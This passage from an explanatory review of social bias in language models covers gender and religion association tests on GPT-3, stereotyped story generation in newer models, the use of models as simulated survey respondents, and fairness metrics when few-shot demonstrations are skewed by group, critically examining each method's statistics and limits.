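The typical ratio is $e$ raised to the mean log ratio, assuming natural logarithms. The last column rescales the two probabilities to sum to one, as *Bias in Language Models* (2024) does for each occupation in its version of the test.

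These typical ratios are geometric means, because averaging logarithms is equivalent to taking the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ ratios. Suppose female words are four times as likely as male words for nurses and a quarter as likely for sheriffs. The ordinary average of 4 and 0.25 is about 2.1, which suggests a female lean. The geometric mean is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.25} = 1$, so the two leans cancel. A score of zero can therefore result from strong stereotypes in opposite directions.

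Adding "competent" to the prompt cut the typical ratio by almost two-thirds. Adding "incompetent" also lengthens the prompt but had almost no effect, so the shift probably comes from the meaning of "competent". The ratio doesn't show how often GPT-3 would mention gender, since the most likely word after "The detective was a" may not indicate gender. It also doesn't show whether the model exaggerates the real gender imbalance in each occupation.

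A later base model with 530 billion parameters, MT-NLG, gave a similar result. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that the model leaned male for 78% of 323 occupations, with a mean log ratio of −0.77, or a typical ratio of 0.46. The occupations and template differ from GPT-3's, so the smaller figure isn't good evidence that MT-NLG is less biased.

Brown and colleagues also used Winogender, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers either to a person with a stated occupation or to another participant. One begins "The advisor met with the advisee because she wanted to get advice", and the model has to choose whom "she" refers to. The full GPT-3 got 64.17% right, the highest score of any model size tested. Where the correct answer was the occupation, it scored 81.7% with female pronouns and 76.7% with male ones. The 13-billion-parameter version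 scored 60% with both, and all the smaller versions did better with male pronouns.

Brown and colleagues took this as preliminary evidence that larger models are more robust when bias could cause errors. Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias* also reported some hope that size would help. But GPT-3's overall accuracy was well below both of its scores on the occupation sentences, so it must have done worse on the rest, which include those where the pronoun refers to the participant. A model that tended to pick the occupation regardless of the pronoun could produce the same pattern.

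### Words that appear with each group

A co-occurrence test counts the words that appear in a model's text about a group. To test gender, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 prompts such as "He was very" and "She was very" and generated 800 continuations of each, 50 tokens long. They looked for adjectives and adverbs that appeared more often with one gender than the other. The words for women were mostly about appearance, including "beautiful" (158 times) and "gorgeous" (28). The words for men were more mixed and included "large" (16), "lazy" (14) and "fantastic" (13).

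Most of these counts are small, apart from the one for "beautiful". A list of the most skewed words also leaves out what the groups have in common. When the developers of MT-NLG ran a similar test, almost 80 of the 100 most frequent adjectives were the same for men and women, although "beautiful" ranked second for women.

For race, the prompts included "The {race} man was very" and "People would describe the {race} person as", again with 800 samples each. Brown and colleagues took the words that appeared disproportionately with each race and looked up their sentiment in SentiWordNet, a dictionary that rates how positive or negative words are. On their scale, "wretched" scores −87.5, "sloping" scores 0 and "amicable" scores 87.5. Across seven model sizes, "Asian" had the highest sentiment in three and "Black" had the lowest in five. The differences narrowed slightly in the larger models.

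Brown and colleagues caution that their prompts mention race explicitly, so the results don't show how GPT-3 would write about race in ordinary use. They also note that a word's sentiment can reflect history rather than a judgment of the person. Text about slavery contains many negative words even when it condemns slavery. If GPT-3 had written that a Black man was "very brave in a cruel and unjust time", the words "cruel" and "unjust" would have lowered the score for "Black", although the sentence praises him.

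The MT-NLG results suggest that history explains only part of the gap. That analysis used only the first sentence of each continuation, because later sentences were usually no longer about the person. The words that distinguished continuations about Black people included "civil" and "equal", which plausibly come from writing about civil rights, but also the insults "lazy", "immoral", "animalistic" and "stupid".

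In *At the intersection of humanity and technology*, Palacios Barea, Boeren and Ferreira Goncalves (2023) avoided the problem of scoring isolated words by reading whole passages that GPT-3 wrote about gender and race. They concluded that the model makes existing biases considerably worse and presents ideas akin to white supremacy as fact. However, they deliberately built their prompts around dominant social views, so the objection about priming applies even more strongly to their work.

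For religion, Brown and colleagues used prompts such as "Christians are" for six categories, including atheism. The ten words most characteristic of Islam were "pillars", "terrorism", "fasting", "sheikh", "non-Muslim", "source", "charities", "Levant", "Allah" and "prophet". "Violent" and "terrorist" were also among the top 40. Other religions had unflattering words too, such as "ignorant" and "judgmental" for Christianity. The word counts don't distinguish sentences that call Muslims terrorists from sentences that object to the label.

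### "Two Muslims walked into a"

Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, counted violent completions instead of individual words. They gave GPT-3 the prompt "Two Muslims walked into a", a common opening for a joke, 100 times. They classed a completion as violent if it contained a listed term such as "shooting", "bomb" or "kill", and 66 of the 100 did. For other religious groups the rate was between 5% and 15%, with Christians at the top, according to the summary in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026).

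With 100 completions, the standard error of the 66% figure is about 5 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. The weapons and settings varied, so GPT-3 wasn't just repeating a few news stories. The completions were still consistently violent when the prompt had the two Muslims walking into a mosque "to worship peacefully". In a separate test, GPT-3 completed the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. It completed the same analogy for "Jewish" with "money" 5% of the time.

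The keyword list probably inflates the violence rate. It contains "shot", and in one completion that Abid and colleagues reproduce from a later test, two Muslims order shots of vodka. In *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) checked the violent completions from their own follow-up by hand. In 27% of them, the person in the prompt was not the perpetrator, and in another 16% it was unclear whether the act was a crime. If both corrections applied to the original 66 completions without overlapping, about 38 would remain, which is still more than twice the uncorrected rate for Christians.

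#### Adding a positive sentence

Abid and colleagues then placed a compliment before the prompt, as in "Muslims are hard-working. Two Muslims walked into a". With 50 positive adjectives, the average rate of violent completions fell from 66% to 46%. When they repeated the test with only the six most effective adjectives, the rate fell to 20%, still above the 13–15% for Christians.

The most effective adjectives, such as "hard-working" and "luxurious", apparently worked by moving the text to a different subject. "Calm", an opposite of "violent", had no significant effect. After "Muslims are luxurious", the completions often dealt with money, such as an enormous restaurant bill, though in one the two men still robbed a bank. Abid and colleagues acknowledge that this redirection makes the method unsuitable as a general remedy. They don't report a control with a neutral sentence, such as "Muslims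 are numerous", so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the praise and how much from adding any sentence at all.

#### After alignment training

Hemmatian and Varshney ran their follow-up on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had aligned using human ratings. They compared its completions of prompts about Muslims, Christians and Hindus. The person in the prompt committed a violent crime in only five of the 600 completions of prompts that named a religion, and all five were about Muslims.

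They then replaced the explicit religious cue with invented names that implied a religion, such as "Ayman Elamin". Of 480 completions, 30 were violent: 18 for Muslim names, 8 for Christian names and 4 for Hindu names. Alignment had reduced the response to the word "Muslim" much more than the response to Muslim names. Names of real celebrities from nonviolent fields produced 14 violent completions, perhaps because the model had other information about some of them.

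In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) found a much stronger bias in ChatGPT than in the earlier InstructGPT when the prompt named the religion, although it was weaker than in the original GPT-3. When the prompt instead used personal names associated with a religion, ChatGPT and InstructGPT produced violent text at similar rates.

### Stories with no stated identity

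The GPT-3 tests supply a group and examine the description that follows. Researchers can also supply a role and see which group the model assigns to it. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues did this in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, using 500,000 short stories from ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Their 100 prompts described Americans at school, at work and in relationships without mentioning race, gender or sexual orientation. Half involved unequal roles, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

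Shieh and colleagues estimated race from the characters' names and compared the results with the US Census. In stories without unequal roles, 71% to 84% of characters were White, depending on the model and setting. For the unequal roles, they computed a subordination ratio:

$$R_{\text{sub}} = \frac{p(\text{group} \mid \text{subordinate role})}{p(\text{group} \mid \text{dominant role})}$$

A value above 1 means that the group appears more often in the weaker role. The counts for some common names in the school stories show the pattern:

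| Name | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 134 |

In one of Claude 2.0's stories, John tutors Maria in Spanish, although she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her native language.

Shieh and colleagues report that some groups were hundreds or thousands of times more likely to be subordinate. The largest ratios come from names that strongly signal a group and almost never appear in the dominant role, which makes the denominator close to zero. With all names included, the ratios are much smaller but still large, for example 3.75 for Asian women at work and 7.7 for Asian men at school. The Maria and Juan counts are too lopsided to be explained by small samples.

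Models don't overrepresent White characters in every task. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared four models' descriptions of imaginary workers in 41 occupations with labor statistics. White workers were underrepresented by about 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic and Asian workers were overrepresented by 17 and 12. Shieh and colleagues used different models and a different task, so either difference could explain the reversal.

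### The occupation test on newer models

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) roughly repeated GPT-3's occupation test using stories. They asked ten aligned models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to begin a story about a character with a given occupation and include the character's full name. Each model wrote 75 openings for each of 106 occupations, and software inferred the characters' gender from their names.

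The lean had reversed, with women typically making up between 65% and more than 80% of the characters. Women made up at least 80% in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. But the order of the occupations, from most female to most male, still followed stereotypes. Chen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For all ten models, the ranking agreed more closely with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems than with the actual workforce. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.57 for the ratings and 0.54 for the workforce. An average such as GPT-3's mean log ratio would reflect the shift toward women but not the stereotyped order.

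Chen and colleagues suspect that alignment training caused the shift, because the older base model GPT-2 XL made 82% of its characters male. This is weak evidence, since GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training text. Comparing a base model with its own aligned version would give stronger evidence.

Whether a model favors male or female pronouns also depends on the form of the prompt. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4, GPT-4o, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro favored female pronouns in one format with complete sentences, but male pronouns when they had to fill a blank or finish a sentence. The switch from sentence completion to storytelling may therefore explain part of the difference between GPT-3's results and those of Chen and colleagues. The subject of the story also matters. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) found female main characters in only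 2.2% of 23,800 animal stories from six models. GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65.2% of its stories, compared with 39.8% of similar stories that people completed.

### A broader test in 2026

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and left the rest open. Three language models then extracted 19 characteristics from each story, among them gender, religion, education and occupation. The researchers looked for pairs that occurred together unusually often, using a measure called lift:

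$$\text{Lift}(a, b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

If 2% of all characters are Jewish but 7% of high-income characters are, the lift is 3.5. Le Jeune and colleagues kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2. They then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted it as harmful if the median answer was at least 4 out of 5.

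Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All of them linked nonbinary characters with the arts, and 10 linked high income with being Jewish. Some of the other associations, such as the link between low income and little schooling, reflect real patterns, so a "harmful" association is not necessarily false. None of the 19 characteristics concerns race or violence, so the study cannot show whether GPT-3's association between Muslims and violence persists in these models.

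Le Jeune and colleagues found no detectable difference in bias between larger and smaller models, and models that users rated more highly had slightly more harmful associations. They also report that the gender balance of characters varied within a single company's models. About 60% of GPT-5.4's characters were women, while about 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men.

Prompts that told the models to avoid stereotypes tended to reduce harmful associations, but prompts that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters produced about as many as prompts with no instruction.

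## GPT-3 answers surveys in the place of described people

Surveys are slow and expensive. A model that learned from its training text how opinions differ between groups could perhaps stand in for some respondents. In sociodemographic prompting, a researcher describes a person in the prompt by traits such as age, race and party, and asks the model to answer as that person would. The researcher wants the cue to change the answer, so a gap between groups' answers is not bias in itself, but it is a fault if it differs from the gap among real people.

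### Backstories from real respondents

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gave the original GPT-3 thousands of first-person backstories, each restating a real American's survey answers. One begins "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican" and goes on to race, gender, income and age. The researchers called GPT-3's answers "silicon samples" and compared them with the human respondents' answers on three tasks.

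In one task, GPT-3 completed a backstory with a list of four words describing Democrats or Republicans. For the conservative above, it described Democrats as "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". The researchers hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists, some by GPT-3 and some by humans. The judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% for random guessing.

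Another task was to predict votes in three presidential elections. Each backstory contained up to ten facts, including party, ideology, race and church attendance, and ended with a phrase such as "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers took whichever candidate GPT-3 considered likelier as the vote. It matched the respondent's own report this often:

| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
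| All | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |
| White | 82% | 85% | 89% |
| Black | 97% | 96% | 94% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have contained the 2020 election results. The model's predictions still closely matched individual votes that year, but it gave an average probability of 47.2% for a Trump vote, while 41.2% of respondents voted for him. This 6-point error was larger than the errors for the Republican candidate in 2012 (1.3 points) and 2016 (4.5 points).

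The last task was a mock interview. The prompt held eleven questions with one respondent's real answers, then a twelfth for GPT-3 to answer. This is close to a few-shot prompt, except that all the examples concern the same person. The researchers used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), to measure how strongly pairs of answers were related. On average, the values for GPT-3 and the humans differed by only 0.026, though this average could hide larger differences in opposite directions.

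### Algorithmic fidelity

Algorithmic fidelity is the term that Argyle and colleagues use for how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. They propose four criteria:

1. **Social science Turing test:** readers cannot tell the model's text from comparable human text.
2. **Backward continuity:** readers can infer the attitudes and demographics in the prompt from the text.
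3. **Forward continuity:** the text follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
4. **Pattern correspondence:** ideas, demographics and behavior relate to one another as they do in human data.

The criteria have no numerical thresholds. Argyle and colleagues ask for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups, and they want researchers to establish fidelity separately for each model and topic. They suggest that a silicon sample could then help to pilot survey questions cheaply. The word lists cost them $29. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), four of the six researchers again emphasize validating a model's output before drawing conclusions about people.

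Silicon sampling also tries to correct for the fact that people who write online are not a representative sample of the public. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a background, then

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\, P(B)$$

The researcher takes $P(B)$, the share of people with each background, from a representative survey. The model supplies only $P(V \mid B)$, how people with a given background vote. If the model's estimate is wrong for one background, a better mix of backgrounds won't correct the error.

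### How predictable the question is

American presidential votes are unusually easy to predict from a description of the voter. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much of the variation in people's answers such descriptions can explain. For the 2012 presidential vote, a linear regression on demographics, attitudes and behavior explained 72% of the variance. Across ten collections of judgments about short texts, such as how toxic a tweet is, personal variables explained between 0.5% and 10.6%.

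They then had models answer 21 election-survey questions on behalf of 600 described respondents. Models did better on questions that a regression could also predict well. One of the best, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu-2, captured 81% of the variance that the regression explained. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the descriptions barely helped even the best models.

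The results for GPT-3 fit this. Party or ideology alone was enough for it to predict many votes, and for independents in 2020 it did little better than a coin toss. The 97% match for Black respondents in 2012 is also less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Argyle and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.31 for this group, which implies that $p_e$ was about 0.96. Nearly all of these respondents voted for Obama, so always answering "Obama" would have done about as well. Kappa was 0.69 for the whole sample, so the backstories contained a lot of useful information.

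### Why a group's average does not predict a member's answer

Suppose 60% of one group favor a policy and 40% of another group of the same size do. A survey researcher would consider this 20-point gap large. But each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average of 0.5, and a yes-or-no answer with that overall average has a variance of 0.25. Group membership therefore explains $0.1^2 / 0.25 = 4\%$ of the variance. A guess that a member of the first group favors the policy will be wrong 40% of the time.

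A simulation that reproduces the group percentages exactly is even less accurate about individuals. If it answers "in favor" at random 60% of the time, it matches a randomly chosen member of the first group with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. A simulation in which every member favors the policy matches 60% of them. A model can therefore score higher on individual accuracy by leaving out the minority opinion in each group.

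Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, tested how accurately 17 models could predict individual people's ratings of texts. They asked the models how a person of a stated gender, race, age, education and political affiliation would rate a text. Giving InstructGPT the real profile of the person who had rated the text raised its accuracy from 43% to 44% on toxicity and from 34% to 37% on sentiment.

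A much newer model has the same difficulty. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) studied 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the current version of which uses Claude Opus 5.5. Given demographic facts about a person, the model matched that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 60.4% of the time. Always choosing the sample's most common answer to each question matched 59.3% of the time.

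Hu and Collier offer two explanations. People's views depend on individual experience as well as the groups they belong to, which limits any method that uses only group membership. Models may also portray a group as more uniform than it is.

### Faithful differences and caricatures

In the invented example, a faithful simulation would give 60% and 40%, keeping the dissenters in both groups. A simulation that gave 95% and 5% would get the direction of the difference right but exaggerate its size and leave out most of the dissenters.

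Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define caricature as individuation plus exaggeration. Individuation means that a reader or a classifier can tell the simulated person's text from text by an unspecified "person". That is acceptable, since real groups do differ on some topics. Exaggeration means that the text overplays the persona's defining traits at the expense of the topic. They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers for 15 personas, with 100 outputs for each combination of persona and topic, and scored exaggeration as

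$$\frac{s_{\text{persona+topic}} - s_{\text{topic}}}{s_{\text{persona}} - s_{\text{topic}}}$$

Each $s$ is the average similarity of a set of texts to an axis that runs from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona. The subscripts show what the prompt specified. A score of 0 means the text reads like anyone's comment on the topic, and a score of 1 means it reads like a general statement of the persona's identity.

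In the forum comments, nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. On "Computers and Electronics", GPT-4 wrote about identity issues when writing as a nonbinary person, but about the topic when writing as a person with no specified demographics.

The score misses some stereotypes. GPT-4's texts for women scored low, although they included praise for a new vacuum cleaner. The method also compares the model's texts only with one another, so it can't be used to judge whether a gap between groups is the right size, which requires answers from real members of the groups.

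Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared answers from four models with answers from 3,200 human participants, covering 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers used six measures to check which of the two the models' answers resembled more. When asked what life in America is like for the group, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for nonbinary people and 23 for White people. GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, wrote that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. The researchers found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a text was toxic.

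They attribute the resemblance to training text, where explicit mentions of a group often come from people outside it. Results from prompts with names partly support this explanation. Names such as Darnell Pierre often moved the answers closer to those of real Black participants than the label "Black man" did, though names helped less for White personas.

The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

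Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the training objective, which rewards likely text. This doesn't fully explain it, because a model that predicted text perfectly would assign every answer, including rare ones, its true probability. Alignment training may contribute, but the flattening also appeared in a model whose fine-tuning data left out moralizing answers.

### The wording of a persona

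Beck and colleagues found that adding a demographic profile to the prompt could improve accuracy by up to 8 points, but the effect depended on the model and the task. InstructGPT gained three points on one toxicity dataset and lost three on news articles about global warming. In one extreme case, profiles changed more than 80% of a model's answers, but larger changes did not go with larger improvements.

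Rewording the instruction while keeping the profile the same changed 2% to 14% of InstructGPT's answers, depending on the collection, and 8% to 35% of those from OPT-IML, a 30-billion-parameter model. Hu and Collier, by contrast, found that performance stayed about the same when they reordered or paraphrased the personal facts. Both findings can be true because many answers can change without altering average accuracy. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes*, tested 18 models against a large US election study and again found severe sensitivity to wording, as well as weak results for subgroups.

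*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compares nine ways to describe the same person in five open models. They combine three formats (a direct instruction, the third person and a short interview) with three kinds of cue (a name, a label such as "a Hispanic woman" and a label with its category). In self-descriptions, names and the interview format produced fewer words, such as "resilience" for Black women, that set a group apart from White or male personas. With labels in the third person, as in "Think of a Hispanic woman", the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 answered in a language other than English for 98.8% of Hispanic personas, but it never did so with names.

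However, using names as demographic cues introduces its own errors. Researchers chose the surname Jeanbaptiste to suggest a Black American, but one model treated Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

The study scored survey answers by how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to turn the model's distribution into the human one, so lower scores are better. Random answers scored 0.25. The best model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, scored 0.14 with a label and a direct instruction, and 0.12 with a label in the interview format. Names scored 0.14 in every format, so a cue that reduces stereotyping does not necessarily improve agreement with surveys.

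Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, did worse than random answers. Llama was good at identifying the majority opinion, but it put more than 99.9% of the probability on a single option in 88% of cases. This is the same flattening that Wang and colleagues found in free text.

### More information about each person

The best current defense of simulated respondents relies on much richer descriptions. Park and colleagues had an AI interview each of their 1,052 participants for about two hours, and the participants also completed surveys. The researchers removed from the prompts any questions that overlapped with the test.

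| Information in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The combined prompt closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency, while demographics closed about 5%. It also roughly halved seven of eight statistical distortions, including too little variation and too close a link between attitudes and ideology. It did not improve predictions in games with real money, where the simulated people behaved more like profit maximizers than the participants did. The method needs hours of material from each person, so it may replace a follow-up survey but not the first contact.

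According to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), describing a person's values predicts survey answers better than describing their demographics or listing some of their answers as few-shot examples. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that personas made from unrelated behavioral data rarely beat a prompt with a single demographic attribute.

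Accuracy still depends on the topic when the prompt includes a person's other answers. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested this on a Taiwanese election survey. Models predicted 52% of unseen answers correctly, within six percentage points of the accuracy of a statistical model trained on the same population. Accuracy ranged from 67% for partisan attitudes to 23% for views on sovereignty.

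The case for demographic prompts is stronger when the aim is to compare groups. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got the direction of group differences right in 82.9% of cases and a purpose-built system in 84.3%, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. However, the scoring counts an unchanged answer as half right, and a model can get the direction right while exaggerating the difference.

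The size of the error can also vary by group. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes a test by G. Elliott Morris and Verasight, a company that surveys real people and so has a commercial interest in the result. The average error for major demographic groups was about 8 points, but reached 15 for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that an earlier study in Singapore found simulations more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas than for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

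A simulation can match the real percentages on every question and still produce unrealistic respondents. Suppose half of a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. A simulation that draws each answer independently gets 50% yes on each question, but half of its respondents answer yes to one and no to the other, which no real person did.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem with 100 questions from each of two US surveys. For each real person, they measured the distance to the simulated respondent with the most similar full set of answers. They divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person. A ratio of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would.

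Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the other. A baseline that drew each answer independently from the human percentages scored 1.16 and 1.25. A statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04 and 1.09. Both baselines had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same respondents used for the evaluation. Some results were level with or below those of the independent draws when the researchers used more capable models (such as GPT-5.4), more reasoning or a fuller answer history, but none matched the statistical model.

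## Few-shot examples drawn from different demographic groups

When a lender uses past applicants as examples in a few-shot prompt, the choice of applicants could affect how the model treats the next one. Researchers have mostly tested this with real records that include the correct answer, so they can compare a model's errors on women with its errors on men. Unlike a paired test, this compares different people, who may differ in jobs and schooling as well as sex.

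### Selection rates and error rates

Much of this research uses the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census. The model reads a person's age, education, occupation, sex and other details and predicts whether the person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Let $A$ be the person's group (1 for men, 0 for women), $Y$ the true answer (1 for a high income) and $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction.

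Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, which means that the model predicts a high income for the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1)$$

Researchers report departures from it as the difference between the two rates or as their ratio. Neither figure takes into account whether the predictions are right. The true-positive rate does, because it is the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies:

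$$TPR_a = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = a)$$

The difference between two groups is the true-positive-rate gap. The false-positive rate, $FPR_a$, is the share of low earners whom the model wrongly takes for high earners. Equalized odds requires both rates to be the same in each group, and a common score for it is the larger of the two gaps:

$$\max\left(|TPR_1 - TPR_0|,\; |FPR_1 - FPR_0|\right)$$

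Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-3.5 on 256 men and 256 women from the Adult data, half of each with high incomes. In one run the prompt held eight demonstrations, all of them women. Their published rates correspond to these counts:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High earners predicted to have a high income | 95 of 128 (74%) | 79 of 128 (62%) |
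| Low earners predicted to have a high income | 34 of 128 (27%) | 13 of 128 (10%) |
| Everyone predicted to have a high income | 129 of 256 (50%) | 92 of 256 (36%) |

The selection rates differ by 14 percentage points, and their ratio is 92/129 = 0.71. The true-positive rates differ by 12.5 points and the false-positive rates by 16.4 points. The equalized-odds score is the larger of these two differences, 16.4 points.

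The measures can disagree when high incomes are more common in one group. If $\pi_a$ is the share of group $a$ with a high income, then

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = a) = \pi_a\, TPR_a + (1 - \pi_a)\, FPR_a$$

Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes, and the model has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% for both. It satisfies equalized odds, but it predicts high incomes for 31% of men and 17% of women. A model that made no mistakes would have a larger gap, of 20 points. Whether such a gap is bias depends on how the predictions are used. An accurate income forecast should produce it, but a lender may not want to reproduce a difference that came from past discrimination.

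### Balanced and one-sided demonstrations

The simplest test of whether a model picks up a bias from its demonstrations is to use only demonstrations that share the same bias. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, did this with WinoBias, a set of sentences in which the model has to work out which occupation a pronoun refers to. The right answer fits a gender stereotype in half of the sentences and contradicts one in the other half. They gave 16 demonstrations to a later version of GPT-3 and measured its accuracy on the harder sentences, where grammar alone does not determine the answer.

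| Demonstrations | Accuracy, stereotypical | Accuracy, counter-stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 89.2% | 81.1% | 8.1 |
| All stereotypical | 93.4% | 42.4% | 51.0 |
| All counter-stereotypical | 50.8% | 80.8% | −30.0 |

Every demonstration in these prompts had a correct answer, so the model went wrong by following a pattern in accurate examples. Even on counter-stereotypical sentences, the model scored about the same with the counter-stereotypical prompt as with the balanced one. The counter-stereotypical prompt also lowered accuracy from over 95% to between 51% and 57% on sentences where grammar determines the answer.

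The order of the examples also mattered. When the researchers moved all the stereotypical examples in the balanced prompt to the end, the gap grew from 8.1 points to 13.2. Moving the counter-stereotypical examples to the end widened it to 21.0, still in favor of stereotypical answers, whereas a simple preference for the most recent pattern would have narrowed it.

Si and colleagues ran a second test with BBQ, a collection of multiple-choice questions about nine characteristics, including age, race and religion. Some questions are ambiguous because the text mentions two people but gives no evidence about, for example, which of them steals things, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. Eight ambiguous demonstrations whose answers always followed the stereotype cut accuracy on these questions to 2.6% and gave a bias score of 24.7, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 100 means always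 following the stereotype. Demonstrations whose answers always went against the stereotype had almost the same effect, with 2.5% accuracy and a bias score of 23.6.

Si and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 picks up the bias in its demonstrations. The second result suggests a different explanation for BBQ, since a model that had copied the direction of the answers would have tended to answer against stereotypes. GPT-3 seems to have learned to always name a person, and then relied on its own associations to choose which one. An instruction to treat groups equally and to choose the unknown option when information is lacking raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 2.6% to 96.6%. But accuracy on questions with a clear answer fell from 97.3% to 51.5%, so the model was now also choosing the unknown option when the question contained enough information to answer.

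*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad set of trustworthiness tests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used 32 demonstrations from the Adult data. In the balanced prompt, high incomes were equally common among men and women. In the most skewed prompt, every man had a high income and every woman a low one. The 200 people in the test set did not have this skew. The gap between the shares of men and women that GPT-4 predicted to have high incomes rose from 10 points with the balanced prompt to 28 with the skewed one. GPT-3.5's gap rose from 3 points to 12.

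Only an extreme prompt produced this effect. When high incomes were 50 points more common among the men in the demonstrations than among the women, the gaps were 11 points for GPT-4 and 3 for GPT-3.5, almost the same as with the balanced prompt. With no demonstrations, they were 21 points for GPT-4 and 17 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had a smaller gap with 32 examples of rich men and poor women than with none.

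In another experiment, high incomes were 50 points more common among the men in the test set, and the demonstrations were balanced. GPT-4's results were:

| Balanced demonstrations | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Equalized-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5% | 71 points | 95 points |
| 16 | 78.0% | 38 points | 27 points |
| 32 | 75.0% | 30 points | 13 points |

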